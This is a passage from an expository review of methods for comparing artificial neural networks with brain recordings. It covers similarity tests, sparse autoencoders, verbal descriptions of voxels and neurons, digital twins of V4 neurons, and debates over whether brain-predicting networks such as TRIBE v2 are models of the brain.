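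Höfling and colleagues used RSA for their main analysis because ridge regression already predicted responses as well as other brains did. Under ridge regression, V-JEPA 2 predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. They argue that a good model of V1 shouldn't do this, since features become more complex along the visual pathway. A single layer could do it by containing the features of several regions side by side. That layer would be useful for predicting V1 but a poor model of it, so rejecting it seems right if the aim is to model that region.

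The test depends on the researcher's choice of regions and layers. Höfling and colleagues considered at most 15 layers per network and chose the one with the best ordinary score for each region, so a different layer might have had a better pattern. They also warn that when all the scores are low, networks can differ from the brain in many ways, and small differences between the networks may not mean much.

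*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses a related method for language, but compares recording units instead of regions. It lists how well a language model's activations predict each unit and compares that list with one derived from brain data. Matched control lists give a baseline for the comparison, and the reliability of the brain-derived list sets a ceiling.

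### Recovered response patterns

Nakamura and colleagues, whose study of areas V1 to V4 is discussed above, take each reliably repeated response pattern in a single region and measure how much of it they can recover from a network or from another person's brain.

The measure depends on the set of patterns that a source's predictions can form. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this set, and *u<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*th reliable pattern, the share of that pattern which the source recovers is

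*c<sub>j</sub>* = ‖*Q*ᵀ*u<sub>j</sub>*‖²

This is 1 if the predictions can form the whole pattern and 0 if they are at right angles to it. To summarise the first *k* patterns, Nakamura and colleagues average these values, giving each the weight ω<sub>*j*</sub>, which is larger for patterns that repeat more reliably:

Σ ω<sub>*j*</sub>*c<sub>j</sub>* / Σ ω<sub>*j*</sub>

If two patterns have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a source that recovers 95% of the first and 25% of the second has a weighted average of 0.81. The summary is the mean of these averages over *k* from 1 to 10.

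In the 29 closely matched pairs of trained and random networks, accuracy differed by only 0.0024 on average, but the trained copies' mean recovery was 0.149 higher. In 23 pairs, the recovery gap exceeded 0.035, the threshold based on differences between human brains. The random copy recovered more in two of those 23.

The trained networks' advantage extended beyond the leading pattern. Across all networks, whether or not their accuracy matched, the advantage was 0.137 for the first pattern alone and between 0.178 and 0.189 when averaged over more patterns. So a random network can reproduce a good part of the strongest pattern in early visual cortex, but it tends to miss more of the others. This fits the earlier finding that simple image properties such as contrast can make an untrained network look similar to V1.

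A source might recover the right pattern across voxels but assign it to the wrong photographs, so recovering a pattern doesn't guarantee predicting it accurately. A fit with more independent directions also covers more patterns almost automatically. Nakamura and colleagues chose the number of directions by cross-validation on the training pictures, and the trained networks kept their advantage when every fit had exactly two directions or exactly three. They present recovery as a supplement to accuracy.

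A trained network is also fairly easy to tell apart from one with random weights. For the networks that researchers argue about most, such as CLIP and V-JEPA 2, it would be more useful to test whether two trained networks with the same accuracy recover different patterns in high-level cortex. The method also can't detect unneeded features, so a network could recover every reliable pattern and still contain thousands of units with no counterpart in the brain.

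### Mappings that work between animals

All of these tests leave open which regression to use. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani and colleagues propose choosing it by comparing animals. They look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same set between the network and the brain, in both directions, because a typical animal's responses can both predict other animals' responses and be predicted from them.

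Many researchers assume that a stricter mapping is better at telling mechanisms apart but worse at prediction. Soft matching, for instance, pairs up individual units instead of forming arbitrary weighted sums. Thobani and colleagues argue that being too strict hurts in both respects, because a mapping that can't match V1 in two animals has trouble showing that V1 differs from V4. They measure this with

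(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different animals and *b* is the average dissimilarity between different areas. If a strict mapping gives 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 0.25. A more suitable one that gives 0.2 and 0.5 gets 0.6. A very flexible mapping might bring the values down to 0.15 and 0.25, which gives only 0.4 because different areas now look alike too.

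Thobani and colleagues first tried this on copies of an AlexNet-style network that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. In each layer, the units' weighted sums in two copies were close to linearly related, but their outputs, after a nonlinear function was applied to those sums, were less so. The team therefore built a mapping that undoes the nonlinear function, applies a linear mapping, and then applies the function again. It predicted the other copy's responses much better than ridge regression did and was better at separating layers. They also trained a seven-layer network on a million responses to do the mapping, but it predicted hardly any better than the mapping they had built and separated the layers less well.

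Results from mice were similar but less clear. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the new mapping predicted held-out animals better than ridge regression did, and soft matching did worst. In NSD's human fMRI data, however, ridge regression was best at both predicting other people's responses and separating visual areas. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinear function.

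At least for fMRI, the problem with ridge regression may be that researchers use it only to predict the brain from networks, rather than that it is too flexible. Thobani and colleagues tested this with topographic networks, which are trained with an added constraint that units at nearby positions should respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in visual cortex often do. Networks with and without the constraint predicted brain responses almost equally well. Predicting the networks from the brain separated them more clearly, and those with a constraint of intermediate strength scored best. In earlier work, these networks had also best reproduced the layout of visual cortex.

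So a stricter mapping doesn't have to be less accurate, at least in these data. But Thobani and colleagues compared only a handful of mappings and can't show that any of them is the strictest one that works. A mapping that separates V1 from V4 also won't necessarily separate two theories of how V4 works, which is harder. The reverse direction has the same sampling problem here as in the macaque study, and the team plans to examine it.

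### Do the tests agree?

| Test | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other brains | A network that differs from brains more than they differ from each other | Easy to pass with few animals or sparse recordings |
| Reverse prediction | Features in the network that the brain area seems to lack | Unrecorded neurons can make a shared feature look absent |
| Alignment patterns | A layer that matches one region but relates wrongly to the others | Depends on the choice of regions, layers and measure |
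| Recovered patterns | Reliable brain responses that the network misses | Needs repeated viewings and ignores unneeded features |
| Mappings between animals | A match that needs more flexibility than two animals do | Nobody knows the best mapping yet |

The tests can give different results because they detect different problems. A network that represents only a few features, all shared with the brain, would do well in reverse prediction but probably miss many of the brain's reliable patterns. A very large network could recover all of those patterns but do badly in reverse prediction.

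The results agree to some extent where the tests overlap. Muzellec and Kar, in macaques, and Thobani and colleagues, in humans, both used reverse prediction to find differences that forward prediction had missed. V-JEPA 2's failure on alignment patterns could have a similar cause if its layers contain many features that a given region lacks, but this would have to be confirmed with reverse prediction. Otherwise the studies used different networks, species and brain areas, so their results can't show whether the tests would favour the same network.

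NSD would be a good dataset for running all five tests on the same set of networks, because it has enough people, visual regions and repeated viewings. If a network did well on all of them, its success would be hard to dismiss as a by-product of flexible regression. The tests would still rest on correlations across a fixed set of photographs, unlike experiments in which researchers synthesise new images to drive a chosen neuron or voxel.

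## Can the method name the features that drive a voxel or a neuron?

Synthesised images can test a claim about what drives a voxel, but it is hard to get such a claim from an encoding model. Suppose a ridge regression predicts a voxel well from 2,304 activations of a language model. It gives each activation a weight, and most of the weights are small but hardly any are exactly zero. A researcher might check what the units with the largest weights respond to, but this often fails to show what drives the voxel.

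One reason is that ridge regression spreads weight over similar units. If two units are identical and predicting the voxel takes a total weight of 1, putting it all on one unit gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while splitting it equally gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. When hundreds of similar units carry an important feature, each can get only a small weight.

The other reason is that single units often respond to several unrelated things. A network seems to represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units, which researchers call superposition. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little when few features are present at once. A unit that belongs to the patterns for faces, clocks and brickwork can help predict a face-selective voxel's response, but labeling the unit "face" would leave out the other things it responds to.

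### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, use a standard version. If *a* is the list of activations for one picture, the encoder computes the features *z* as

*z* = ReLU(*Wa* + *c*)

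ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training determines *W*, which has one row per feature, and the offsets *c*. The decoder multiplies each row of *W* by the value of its feature and adds up the results to rebuild the activations:

*â* = *W*ᵀ*z*

Training tries to make the following sum small:

‖*â* − *a*‖² + α Σ |*z<sub>i</sub>*|

The left-hand term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The right-hand term is a penalty on every active feature, scaled by α.

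To see why this penalty produces zeros, consider a single feature whose row of *W* has length 1. If the activations contain an amount *p* of its pattern, the value that minimizes the loss is *p* − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α at 0.2, a strong feature with a *p* of 3 gets a value of 2.9, and a weak one with a *p* of 0.05 gets zero.

Mao and colleagues used 16 times as many features as activations, or about 12,000 for a layer with 768 activations. They trained the autoencoders on ImageNet pictures, without any brain data.

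### Sparse features in visual cortex

The team then computed the correlation between every feature and every voxel across the NSD photographs, and matched each voxel to the feature with the highest correlation. For a CLIP image encoder, that correlation averaged 0.233 over voxels and volunteers, compared with 0.275 for a trained encoding model. The highest correlation across all voxels and networks was 0.76. Picking the best of about 150,000 features across 12 layers inflates the correlation, but with some 9,000 photographs, chance alone would give a best match of only about 0.05. The features that best matched the areas selective for faces, bodies, places, words and food also responded most strongly to pictures of those things.

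Mao and colleagues left out the ReLU when they matched features to voxels, so the comparison included the negative values that the autoencoder normally sets to zero. But people name a feature by looking at the few pictures that activate it most. A feature named "pizza" this way could match a voxel mainly through thousands of pictures without pizza, for example because its negative values happen to separate beaches from kitchens.

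The network in *Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) describes each of 64 locations in a picture with 128 of 1,000 learned prototypes and sets the rest to zero. The prototypes are recurring visual patterns such as faces, zebras or buildings. The network takes a weighted average of the prototypes over locations, and a single linear layer uses the result to predict the voxels. Each weight in that layer shows how strongly one prototype raises or lowers one voxel's predicted response. With DINOv3 as the starting network, the average correlation in eight category-selective regions rose from 0.338 with the original features to 0.394, or 70% of the noise ceiling.

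So interpretable features don't have to predict less well. But some of the gain may come from the training pictures, because the prototypes were learned from COCO, which also supplied the NSD photographs. The description is also not very sparse, with 128 active prototypes at every location.

Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders directly to brain data. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) used them to split the activity of each NSD region into patterns of voxels. For each pattern, they took the 0.2% of pictures that activated it most and scored how consistently those pictures showed each of about 1,300 concepts, such as open mouths or hands holding objects. They calculated the scores from measured responses they had not used to find the explanations.

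In an average volunteer, the autoencoder's patterns reached a score of 0.5 for 104 concepts, compared with 42 for single voxels and 20 for principal components. Adding responses that an encoding model had predicted for 120,000 more photographs raised the autoencoder's total to 219. That is about a sixth of the concepts, and only 51 reached 0.8. The other concepts may have no pattern of their own in these regions, or the scans may be too noisy to show one.

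### Difficulty and content in language areas

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) applied the idea to speech. Eight people had heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner. An autoencoder extracted about 32,000 features, in five nested sets, from the middle of Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google. The first set has to roughly reconstruct the model's activations by itself, and each later set adds features that capture what the earlier ones missed, so early features tend to be more general than late ones.

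To choose features for a voxel, Lepori and colleagues used the lasso, a regression that minimises

‖*y* − *Xb*‖² + λ Σ |*b<sub>j</sub>*|

The penalty differs from ridge regression's only in using the absolute value of each weight instead of its square. This makes many weights exactly zero, for the same reason that the autoencoder's penalty switches features off. The team then fitted a ridge regression to the features with nonzero weights plus surprisal, the logarithm of a sentence's perplexity. Surprisal is high when the words are hard to predict.

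The lasso kept an average of 18 features per voxel, and these predicted the responses nearly as well as all 2,304 original activations did. Researchers can therefore ask which features each voxel needs.

An earlier analysis of the same scans found that responses varied along two main dimensions, how hard a sentence is to process and how concrete its meaning is. In voxels that respond more to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as any larger set of features. In voxels that respond more to abstract or to concrete sentences, the sparse features improved the predictions considerably. Of 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, a feature for places and scenery lowered the predicted response in 156, and a feature for emotional, informal speech raised it in 144.

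Brain regions showed the same split. Surprisal alone predicted responses relatively well in the frontal language areas, while adding features about content improved predictions more in the temporal areas. Lepori and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets, with different people and different sentences or stories.

They also studied voxels that respond reliably to sentences but follow neither of the two dimensions. Most remained hard to predict, but 32 shared ten features that mainly concern people, such as relationships, pronouns and actions. The team then looked for the same profile in 1,490 other voxels, regardless of location. In the five volunteers who had more than three such voxels, 143 of the 178 lay where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, a region that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. Only 23% of the voxels that the ten features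 predicted well but with a different profile lay there. Because the search ignored location, this is good evidence that the profile identifies a real group of voxels. It is weaker evidence that the group is involved in thinking about other minds, because nobody tested whether these volunteers use the region for that.

The lasso's choice between two identical features is also close to arbitrary, because its penalty is the same however they share the weight. Agreement between the eight volunteers doesn't resolve this, because they all heard the same 200 sentences, so the same features were correlated for everyone. The "scenery" feature could therefore stand for anything else that sentences about places have in common.

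Two of the most frequently chosen features track how many tokens the model splits a sentence into. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the token count mostly reflects how many rare words a sentence contains. Without checking what these features do, one could easily have mistaken them for something more sophisticated.

Lepori and colleagues also found that voxels in language areas rely mainly on the autoencoder's 128 most general features, 0.4% of the total. They take this as a sign that the model and the brain share their main features and not just odd details. But fMRI is coarse, as they acknowledge, and averaging over all the neurons in a voxel could hide fine-grained features even if single neurons represent them.

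### Captions and concept labels

Someone still has to look at a sparse feature's strongest examples and name it. Other methods go straight from the voxel to words. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-MSM*, start with an ordinary ridge regression from CLIP's image features to each voxel, then use the fact that CLIP represents pictures and text in the same format. For every photograph, they compute two numbers:

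- the voxel's predicted response, which is the picture's features multiplied by the voxel's weights and added up;
- the picture's match to a label such as "food", which is the same features multiplied by CLIP's features for that word and added up.

If the two numbers rise and fall together across photographs, the label gets a high score *s<sub>k</sub>* for that voxel. The method then converts the scores into shares:

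exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*)

A voxel with scores of 2 for faces, 1 for bodies and 0 for food would get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Earlier methods of this kind kept only the best label, which hides that a voxel can respond to several things.

Yang and colleagues used only five labels: faces, bodies, places, words and food. The shares always add up to 1, so a voxel that responds to tools would still come out as a mixture of those five. Once the regression has set the voxel's weights, the method no longer uses the voxel's measured responses. It compares two directions within CLIP, so the label can be no better than the regression's fit.

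Yang and colleagues checked their maps against measured activity, including a separate experiment in which the volunteers viewed faces, bodies, places and words. Their maps matched the activity better than maps with one label per voxel. This shows that the method can recover categories researchers already knew, which is easier than discovering new ones.

BrainSCUBA, an earlier method that Yang and colleagues describe, uses CLIP's features to write a caption for the pictures each voxel prefers. It doesn't need a list of labels, so it could in principle find something nobody thought to look for. But its captions depend on a fitted model and on what CLIP represents.

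A fluent caption can also give a false impression of precision. *Can neurons speak?* (Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses recorded spikes to describe in English what a mouse is watching. The system predicts from the spikes the features that CLIP would compute for the current film frame, then passes the predicted features to LLaVA, a language model that describes images. For a stretch of film left out of training, the descriptions had an average similarity of 0.367 to captions of the actual frames.

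In the study, a random caption scores about 0.28. Recordings from V1 needed around 30 neurons to beat that, and higher visual areas needed 50 to 100. With fewer neurons, the system still produced grammatical descriptions of plausible scenes, but they matched the film no better than a random caption did. On this measure, a sentence produced from one neuron's spikes is not reliable evidence of what that neuron represents, although the recordings do separate single cells and the title promises narration "at single-cell resolution".

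### Models small enough to take apart

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) shrank a large model instead of describing its features in words. They began with a network of 60 million parameters that predicts V4 neurons in macaques and ended with a separate small network for each neuron. Each small network has roughly 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the original, and comparable accuracy. They also greatly shrank models of V1 and IT.

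The preprint *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023) compresses a large model of neurons' responses into a small network for each neuron. The large model passed ResNet-50 features through a group of networks trained on 44 recording sessions from three monkeys. It explained a median of 60% of the explainable variance, compared with 45% for the usual linear mapping from ResNet-50. Cowley and colleagues then used the large model to predict each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs, and trained a five-layer network for each neuron to copy those predictions. They removed the filters that contributed least and retrained the rest, stopping when accuracy had dropped by 5%. The final networks explained 55% of the explainable variance and had a median of 164 filters, few enough to show in one diagram.

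Without the copying step, the same five-layer network explained only 11%, because it overfitted when trained directly on the recordings. So a small network can describe V4 responses, but finding it required a huge one.

Cowley and colleagues worked out how one of the small networks responds to small dots. Four filters in its third layer each detect a different corner of a dot's outline. When the dot is small, their outputs overlap and add up to a strong response. The corners of a large dot are too far apart for this, and two other filters that react to long edges reduce the response further. No single filter in the third layer detects dots, and removing one filter in the fourth layer makes the network respond the same way to dots of any size.

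This answer is more detailed than a label because it explains why a large dot fails to excite the neuron. But it describes the small network, and a different set of filters might predict equally well. The team presents the mechanism as a hypothesis about circuits in V4 that others can test.

### Images made to drive a neuron

The direct way to test a proposed feature is to show the animal new images that contain it. In May 2019, two teams published methods for generating images that strongly excite chosen neurons in monkeys (Williams, *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*, 2019). Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used an encoding model of V4 to synthesise the images, then showed them to the animals. The other team used the recorded responses to guide the image generator directly, so errors in an encoding model could not affect its images.

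In 2021, Ratan Murty and colleagues used encoding models to look for exceptions to well-known claims about human visual cortex. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, they screened large collections of photographs for images with strong predicted responses in the areas selective for faces, bodies and places, and synthesised new images with the same aim. The search might have found an unexpected kind of object that also strongly activates the face area, but every image with a very high predicted response clearly belonged to the expected category. The search covered far more images than any scanner session could, though it could only find exceptions that the models predict.

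Cowley and colleagues tested their small networks in monkeys. They fitted the networks to data from earlier sessions, used them to choose or create images, and recorded responses to those images in later sessions. Across 78 neurons, the best photographs from a set of 500,000 drove responses about 2.4 times as strong as random photographs did, and images synthesised from scratch drove responses about 2.5 times as strong. The networks had predicted a clear advantage for the synthesised images over the best photographs, but the measured advantage was small. The networks evidently overestimated responses to images unlike the ones they had learned from.

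The team also altered photographs so slightly that they looked almost the same to a person, using changes that the network predicted would raise or lower the neurons' responses. Responses rose by 84% on average when the changes were meant to raise them, and fell by 33% when they were meant to lower them. Very few of the possible small changes would do this, so the networks must have captured something quite specific about these neurons.

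Willeke et al., in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, also tested synthesised images in the animal. Across 55 neurons, these images drove stronger responses than similar natural pictures did. This result seems to favour synthesis more than the one from Cowley and colleagues, perhaps because their set of 500,000 photographs was more likely to include one that also drove a strong response.

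### Descriptions tested inside a model

In *Letting the neural code speak*, a team from Stanford, Tübingen and MIT combined several of these methods in May 2026. They wanted to know whether a short description in words is enough to make images that drive a neuron. They worked with digital twins, encoding models fitted closely enough to stand in for particular neurons. For each neuron, the procedure had five steps:

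1. The twin predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, and the team took the 15 strongest and, for neurons active enough to be suppressed, the 15 weakest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote a detailed caption for each of these pictures.
3. Gemini then read the captions and summarised what the strongest pictures had in common, and did the same for the weakest.
4. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, drew new pictures from each summary.
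5. The twin predicted the neuron's response to the new pictures, after a search for the best position, size and rotation.

The summaries for V1 described edges, their orientation and how fine the detail was, although nobody had told Gemini what V1 neurons respond to. Those for V4 combined shape, colour and texture, for example a glossy, dark, eye-like form with a bright highlight. The next table shows how many neurons reached each threshold with their best picture. Percentiles refer to the predicted responses to natural images. The baseline columns give results for the same search over position, size and rotation with random pictures.

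| Predicted response | V4 | V4 baseline | V1 | V1 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| Below the 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The descriptions did much better than the baseline, so they clearly carry information about what drives each twin. They worked least well for what suppresses V1 neurons. The paper suggests that too many different pictures may suppress such a neuron for one description to cover, or that words and image generators are too imprecise about orientation and fine detail.

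But the 95th percentile is a fairly lenient threshold. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million pictures lie above it, while the description came from the top 15. A description could therefore miss part of what activates the neuron and still pass. In the eye-like form example, the generated pictures didn't fully reflect that the neuron responds regardless of background colour. Random pictures are also an easy baseline. Pictures generated from other neurons' descriptions would better show whether each description is specific to its neuron.

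The 96.1% figure also applies only to neurons that the twin predicts well. The recordings come from *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, which recorded 394 V4 neurons in two monkeys. The team kept the 205 whose responses the twin predicted with a correlation above 0.4, so the descriptions succeeded for 197 neurons, half of those recorded. The 189 excluded neurons may be just as easy to describe, but a twin that doesn't predict them well can't be used to test this.

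Describing the neurons' preferred pictures in words also loses some of what the neurons have in common. When the team compared V4 neurons by the similarity of their preferred pictures, the neural responses to those pictures had a correlation of 0.52 with a vision network's features for the pictures, but only 0.36 with features of the captions. The correlation was 0.43 for the vision network's features of pictures generated from the short summaries, so generating a picture from the words seems to recover part of the visual information.

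### How errors carry over

No monkey saw any of the generated pictures in this study, so the table describes 205 digital twins of V4 neurons and 438 of V1 neurons, rather than the neurons themselves. The study acknowledges this and calls recordings from animals an essential next step. Its main argument for trusting the twins is that Willeke and colleagues had tested similar ones in monkeys. Those tests support the twins in general, but they didn't test these descriptions, and the images they synthesised differ from the pictures that a text-to-image model produced for this study.

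An error in the twin can pass through all five steps unnoticed. Suppose a V4 neuron responds to curved outlines, and in the photographs used for fitting, curved things were usually glossy. The twin may then give gloss too much weight. If it does, the 15 strongest pictures will be glossy, the captions will mention gloss, the generator will draw something shiny, and the twin will predict a strong response to it. Only a recording from the neuron could show that a matt ball drives it just as strongly.

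The random baseline can't detect this kind of error, because the random pictures go through the same twin. The study also warns that the V4 twin, Gemini and Imagen could agree with one another more than with the brain, because features that are common in ImageNet are easy for all of these models to represent, name and draw. ImageNet supplied the pictures for screening and for training the network inside the twin, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen probably overlap with it. The study suggests repeating the work with other kinds of images, such as scientific or artistic ones, and with twins built on networks trained on different data.

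Reviewers of the work by Willeke and colleagues raised the same issue about the network. The digital twins were built on a ResNet-50, and the preferred images of V4 neurons fell into groups that resembled features known from artificial networks. One reviewer said that using such a network might itself produce this resemblance, and asked whether ResNet was "just re-stating what it already knows". Tests in the animal partly address this objection, since the images did excite the neurons, but they don't show that another type of network would have produced the same images or groups.

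Tests inside the model are therefore less reliable the further the new images are from those the model learned from. Models fitted to ordinary NSD photographs predicted responses to synthetic images clearly worse, and the networks from Cowley and colleagues overestimated responses to the images synthesised with them. Images that look like ordinary photographs should be safer, and the verbal descriptions did produce fairly natural ones. Even so, a search for the image with the highest predicted response will tend to favour images for which the model overestimates the response.

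Testing descriptions inside the model is still useful because it takes little effort. A researcher can discard thousands of bad descriptions this way and test only the best ones in the animal. The most informative pictures for that stage would be ones for which two descriptions predict different responses, such as a matt ball and a shiny cube for the neuron in the example.

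## Is a network that predicts the brain a model of the brain or a tool for studying it?

A digital twin of V4 can help a researcher choose images to show a monkey even if it works nothing like V4. Someone who wants a theory of V4 needs more than accurate predictions, and researchers disagree about how much more. Some regard the network that predicts the most brain and behavioural data as the best available model of the brain. Others think that only controlled experiments can show whether a network is a model of the brain. A third group values prediction mainly because it lets them simulate experiments that would be slow or impossible in people.

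### The case for benchmarks

Laboratories tended to test a few models each on their own data, so it was hard to tell which model was best overall. James DiCarlo, Martin Schrimpf and their colleagues built Brain-Score to address this. It puts the data and scoring code in one place and runs every submitted network through the same tests. The first version, in 2018, averaged a network's scores for predicting responses in V4, predicting responses in IT, and matching primates' behaviour in recognising objects.

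Researchers who treat these networks as models of the brain argue that a theory of vision should make a prediction for any image, which verbal theories can't do. When several models can, researchers can use data to choose between them. They treat a high-scoring network as the leading hypothesis for now, and use low scores on new tests to find where it needs work. They think this approach also addresses mechanism, because the tests match a network's layers to brain areas, so its intermediate steps have to fit as well as its output. The Transmitter's *Trading places* uses Brain-Score as an example of how neuroscience, which traditionally looked for causes, has become more concerned with prediction.

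### The case for controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised this approach in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). Their main objection is that scores on natural images are correlational, because nobody varies one feature while keeping the others fixed.

Shape and texture are an example of features that need separating. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, so a network that represents texture could predict a brain area that represents shape. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many other psychological experiments, including ones on how people group elements of a picture and perceive the relations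 between an object's parts. They concluded that networks explain almost none of the results, and that researchers should judge models by such experiments.

The journal published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies. DiCarlo, Schrimpf and other supporters of Brain-Score objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no alternative model and would have researchers build a separate model for each phenomenon. They said Brain-Score could add the experiments as further tests. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, and that an experiment one network fails counts against that network and helps researchers design the next one. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Geirhos thought both the enthusiasm and the pessimism were overdone, since networks change quickly and a good model should explain as well as predict. Geirhos and colleagues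 had already reduced a network's preference for texture by training it on pictures with altered textures, which supports the point about change.

In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks will have an important role in modelling vision, but still disagreed about what models are for and how to compare them with people.

The lack of a better model is a weak defence, since the best available predictor can still rely on the wrong features. Adding the experiments to Brain-Score is a better answer, but it doesn't settle how much a failure should count. A network that scores 0.9 on nine sets of natural photographs and 0 on a test of shape would average 0.81 and might still lead the ranking, although Bowers and colleagues would consider the 0 the most informative of the ten results.

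### Networks as model organisms

Toneva (2026) accepts much of this criticism in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* but wants to keep using the networks. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in parts of auditory cortex that process basic features of speech. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that tracks the number of letters can predict activity in a region that tracks the sounds. When Toneva's group removed information about word length from a language model, the model could no longer predict this activity. The group recognised the problem only because researchers already understand auditory cortex fairly well.

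Toneva therefore proposes studying a trained network the way biologists study a mouse or a fruit fly. Nobody designed the network's mechanisms to test a theory of the brain, so researchers first have to find out how it works. They can then alter one mechanism at a time and see whether the match with the brain changes. If the match is poor to begin with, they can improve it by "brain-tuning", or training the network further on brain recordings from people listening to a story or watching a film.

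The comparison with animals is limited because a fruit fly shares ancestors with us, which gives us a reason to expect some of the same mechanisms that we don't have for a language model. Brain-tuning can't fully make up for this, because it trains the network to predict brain responses, and what such predictions show is in dispute. But Toneva reports that tuned models also predict new people's responses to new stories, so they learn more than the peculiarities of the recordings used for tuning.

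### TRIBE v2

Unlike most networks in this field, TRIBE v2 learned to predict brain activity directly, so its success is less puzzling. Meta AI announced it in *Introducing TRIBE v2* on 26 March 2026. Three existing networks first turn the stimulus into features: V-JEPA 2 for video, w2v-BERT for sound and Llama 3 for text. A transformer then combines these features and predicts the fMRI response across the brain.

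d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained it on about 452 hours of scans from 25 people who watched videos or listened to stories. They then tested it on 695 other people, with another 666 hours of scans. For comparison, they gave the same features to a linear model, and TRIBE v2 predicted responses better in every dataset. The advantage must therefore come from how the transformer combines the features. In a dataset with many hours of scans per person, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the training time, so each doubling added about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

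TRIBE v2 also predicted the brain responses of people it had not been trained on. In the Human Connectome Project data, where 176 people watched film clips, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. A typical volunteer's own scan correlated with that average about half as well, because a single scan is much noisier than the model's predictions. After further training on up to an hour of a new person's data, the model predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained only on the same person.

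The team then repeated well-known experiments on the model instead of on people. They showed it a picture of a face, place, body or written character for one second every eight seconds. The predicted response peaked five seconds after each picture, as the blood response does, and the areas known to respond most to each category stood out in the predictions. In the language experiments, complex sentences produced stronger predicted responses than simple ones in Broca's area, which researchers associate with syntax. Sentences about emotional pain raised the predicted response in the temporo-parietal junction more than sentences about physical pain did. The predicted maps matched the average maps from volunteers who had done the same experiments, although the model had learned from films, short videos and stories.

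This is good evidence that TRIBE v2 could help researchers plan experiments. Recovering famous results shows that the model learned the strong, reliable differences between brain areas, but new research often concerns much smaller ones. A harder test would be to publish its predictions for experiments that nobody has run yet, and then scan people.

TRIBE v2 is harder to use as a theory of the brain, because its transformer is too flexible for researchers to credit a good prediction to the features alone. d'Ascoli and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining the model on one type of input at a time. Video alone predicted best on average, followed by sound and then text, but text predicted best in language areas and in much of the prefrontal cortex. Combining all three helped most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. But text may predict a region best simply because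 Llama 3's features represent the topic of a scene better than V-JEPA 2's do.

### Perturbing a simulated brain

*Noema* (Adeli, 2026) goes further by simulating changes to the brain itself. Noema is a single transformer that can predict brain activity from an image, decode what a person saw, or fill in the activity of some regions from that of others. Adeli trained it separately on two 7-tesla fMRI datasets. Of the models compared, it scored best at predicting responses and at completing partial activity when given the image. Training it also took fewer steps than training a specialist model for each task.

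For any image, a researcher can change the activity Noema predicts in one region and see how its predictions for other regions change. Adeli compared the results with scans of people who saw the same image several times. Activity in two regions often rises and falls together across viewings, and Noema reproduced these correlations more closely than a ridge regression did.

Still, two regions can vary together because both depend on how attentive the person is, or because breathing affects both signals. If so, changing one region would affect the other in the model but not in a real brain. Perturbing a region in Noema causes changes elsewhere in the model, but the evidence used to check those changes is correlational. Adeli's suggestion to use these perturbations to screen hypotheses seems reasonable, but to confirm one, researchers would have to stimulate a region in a person or an animal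 and record from the others.

### Brunton and Mineault

*Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or began building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Stanford plans to collect data for five years, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026).

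Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated the value of this work in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026, and were due to continue at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting four days later. The society's *Featured Panel Sessions* summarises their positions. Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without a body limits what researchers can learn. Mineault replies that large brain models are creating a shared body of data and tools in which prediction makes it easier to discover mechanisms.

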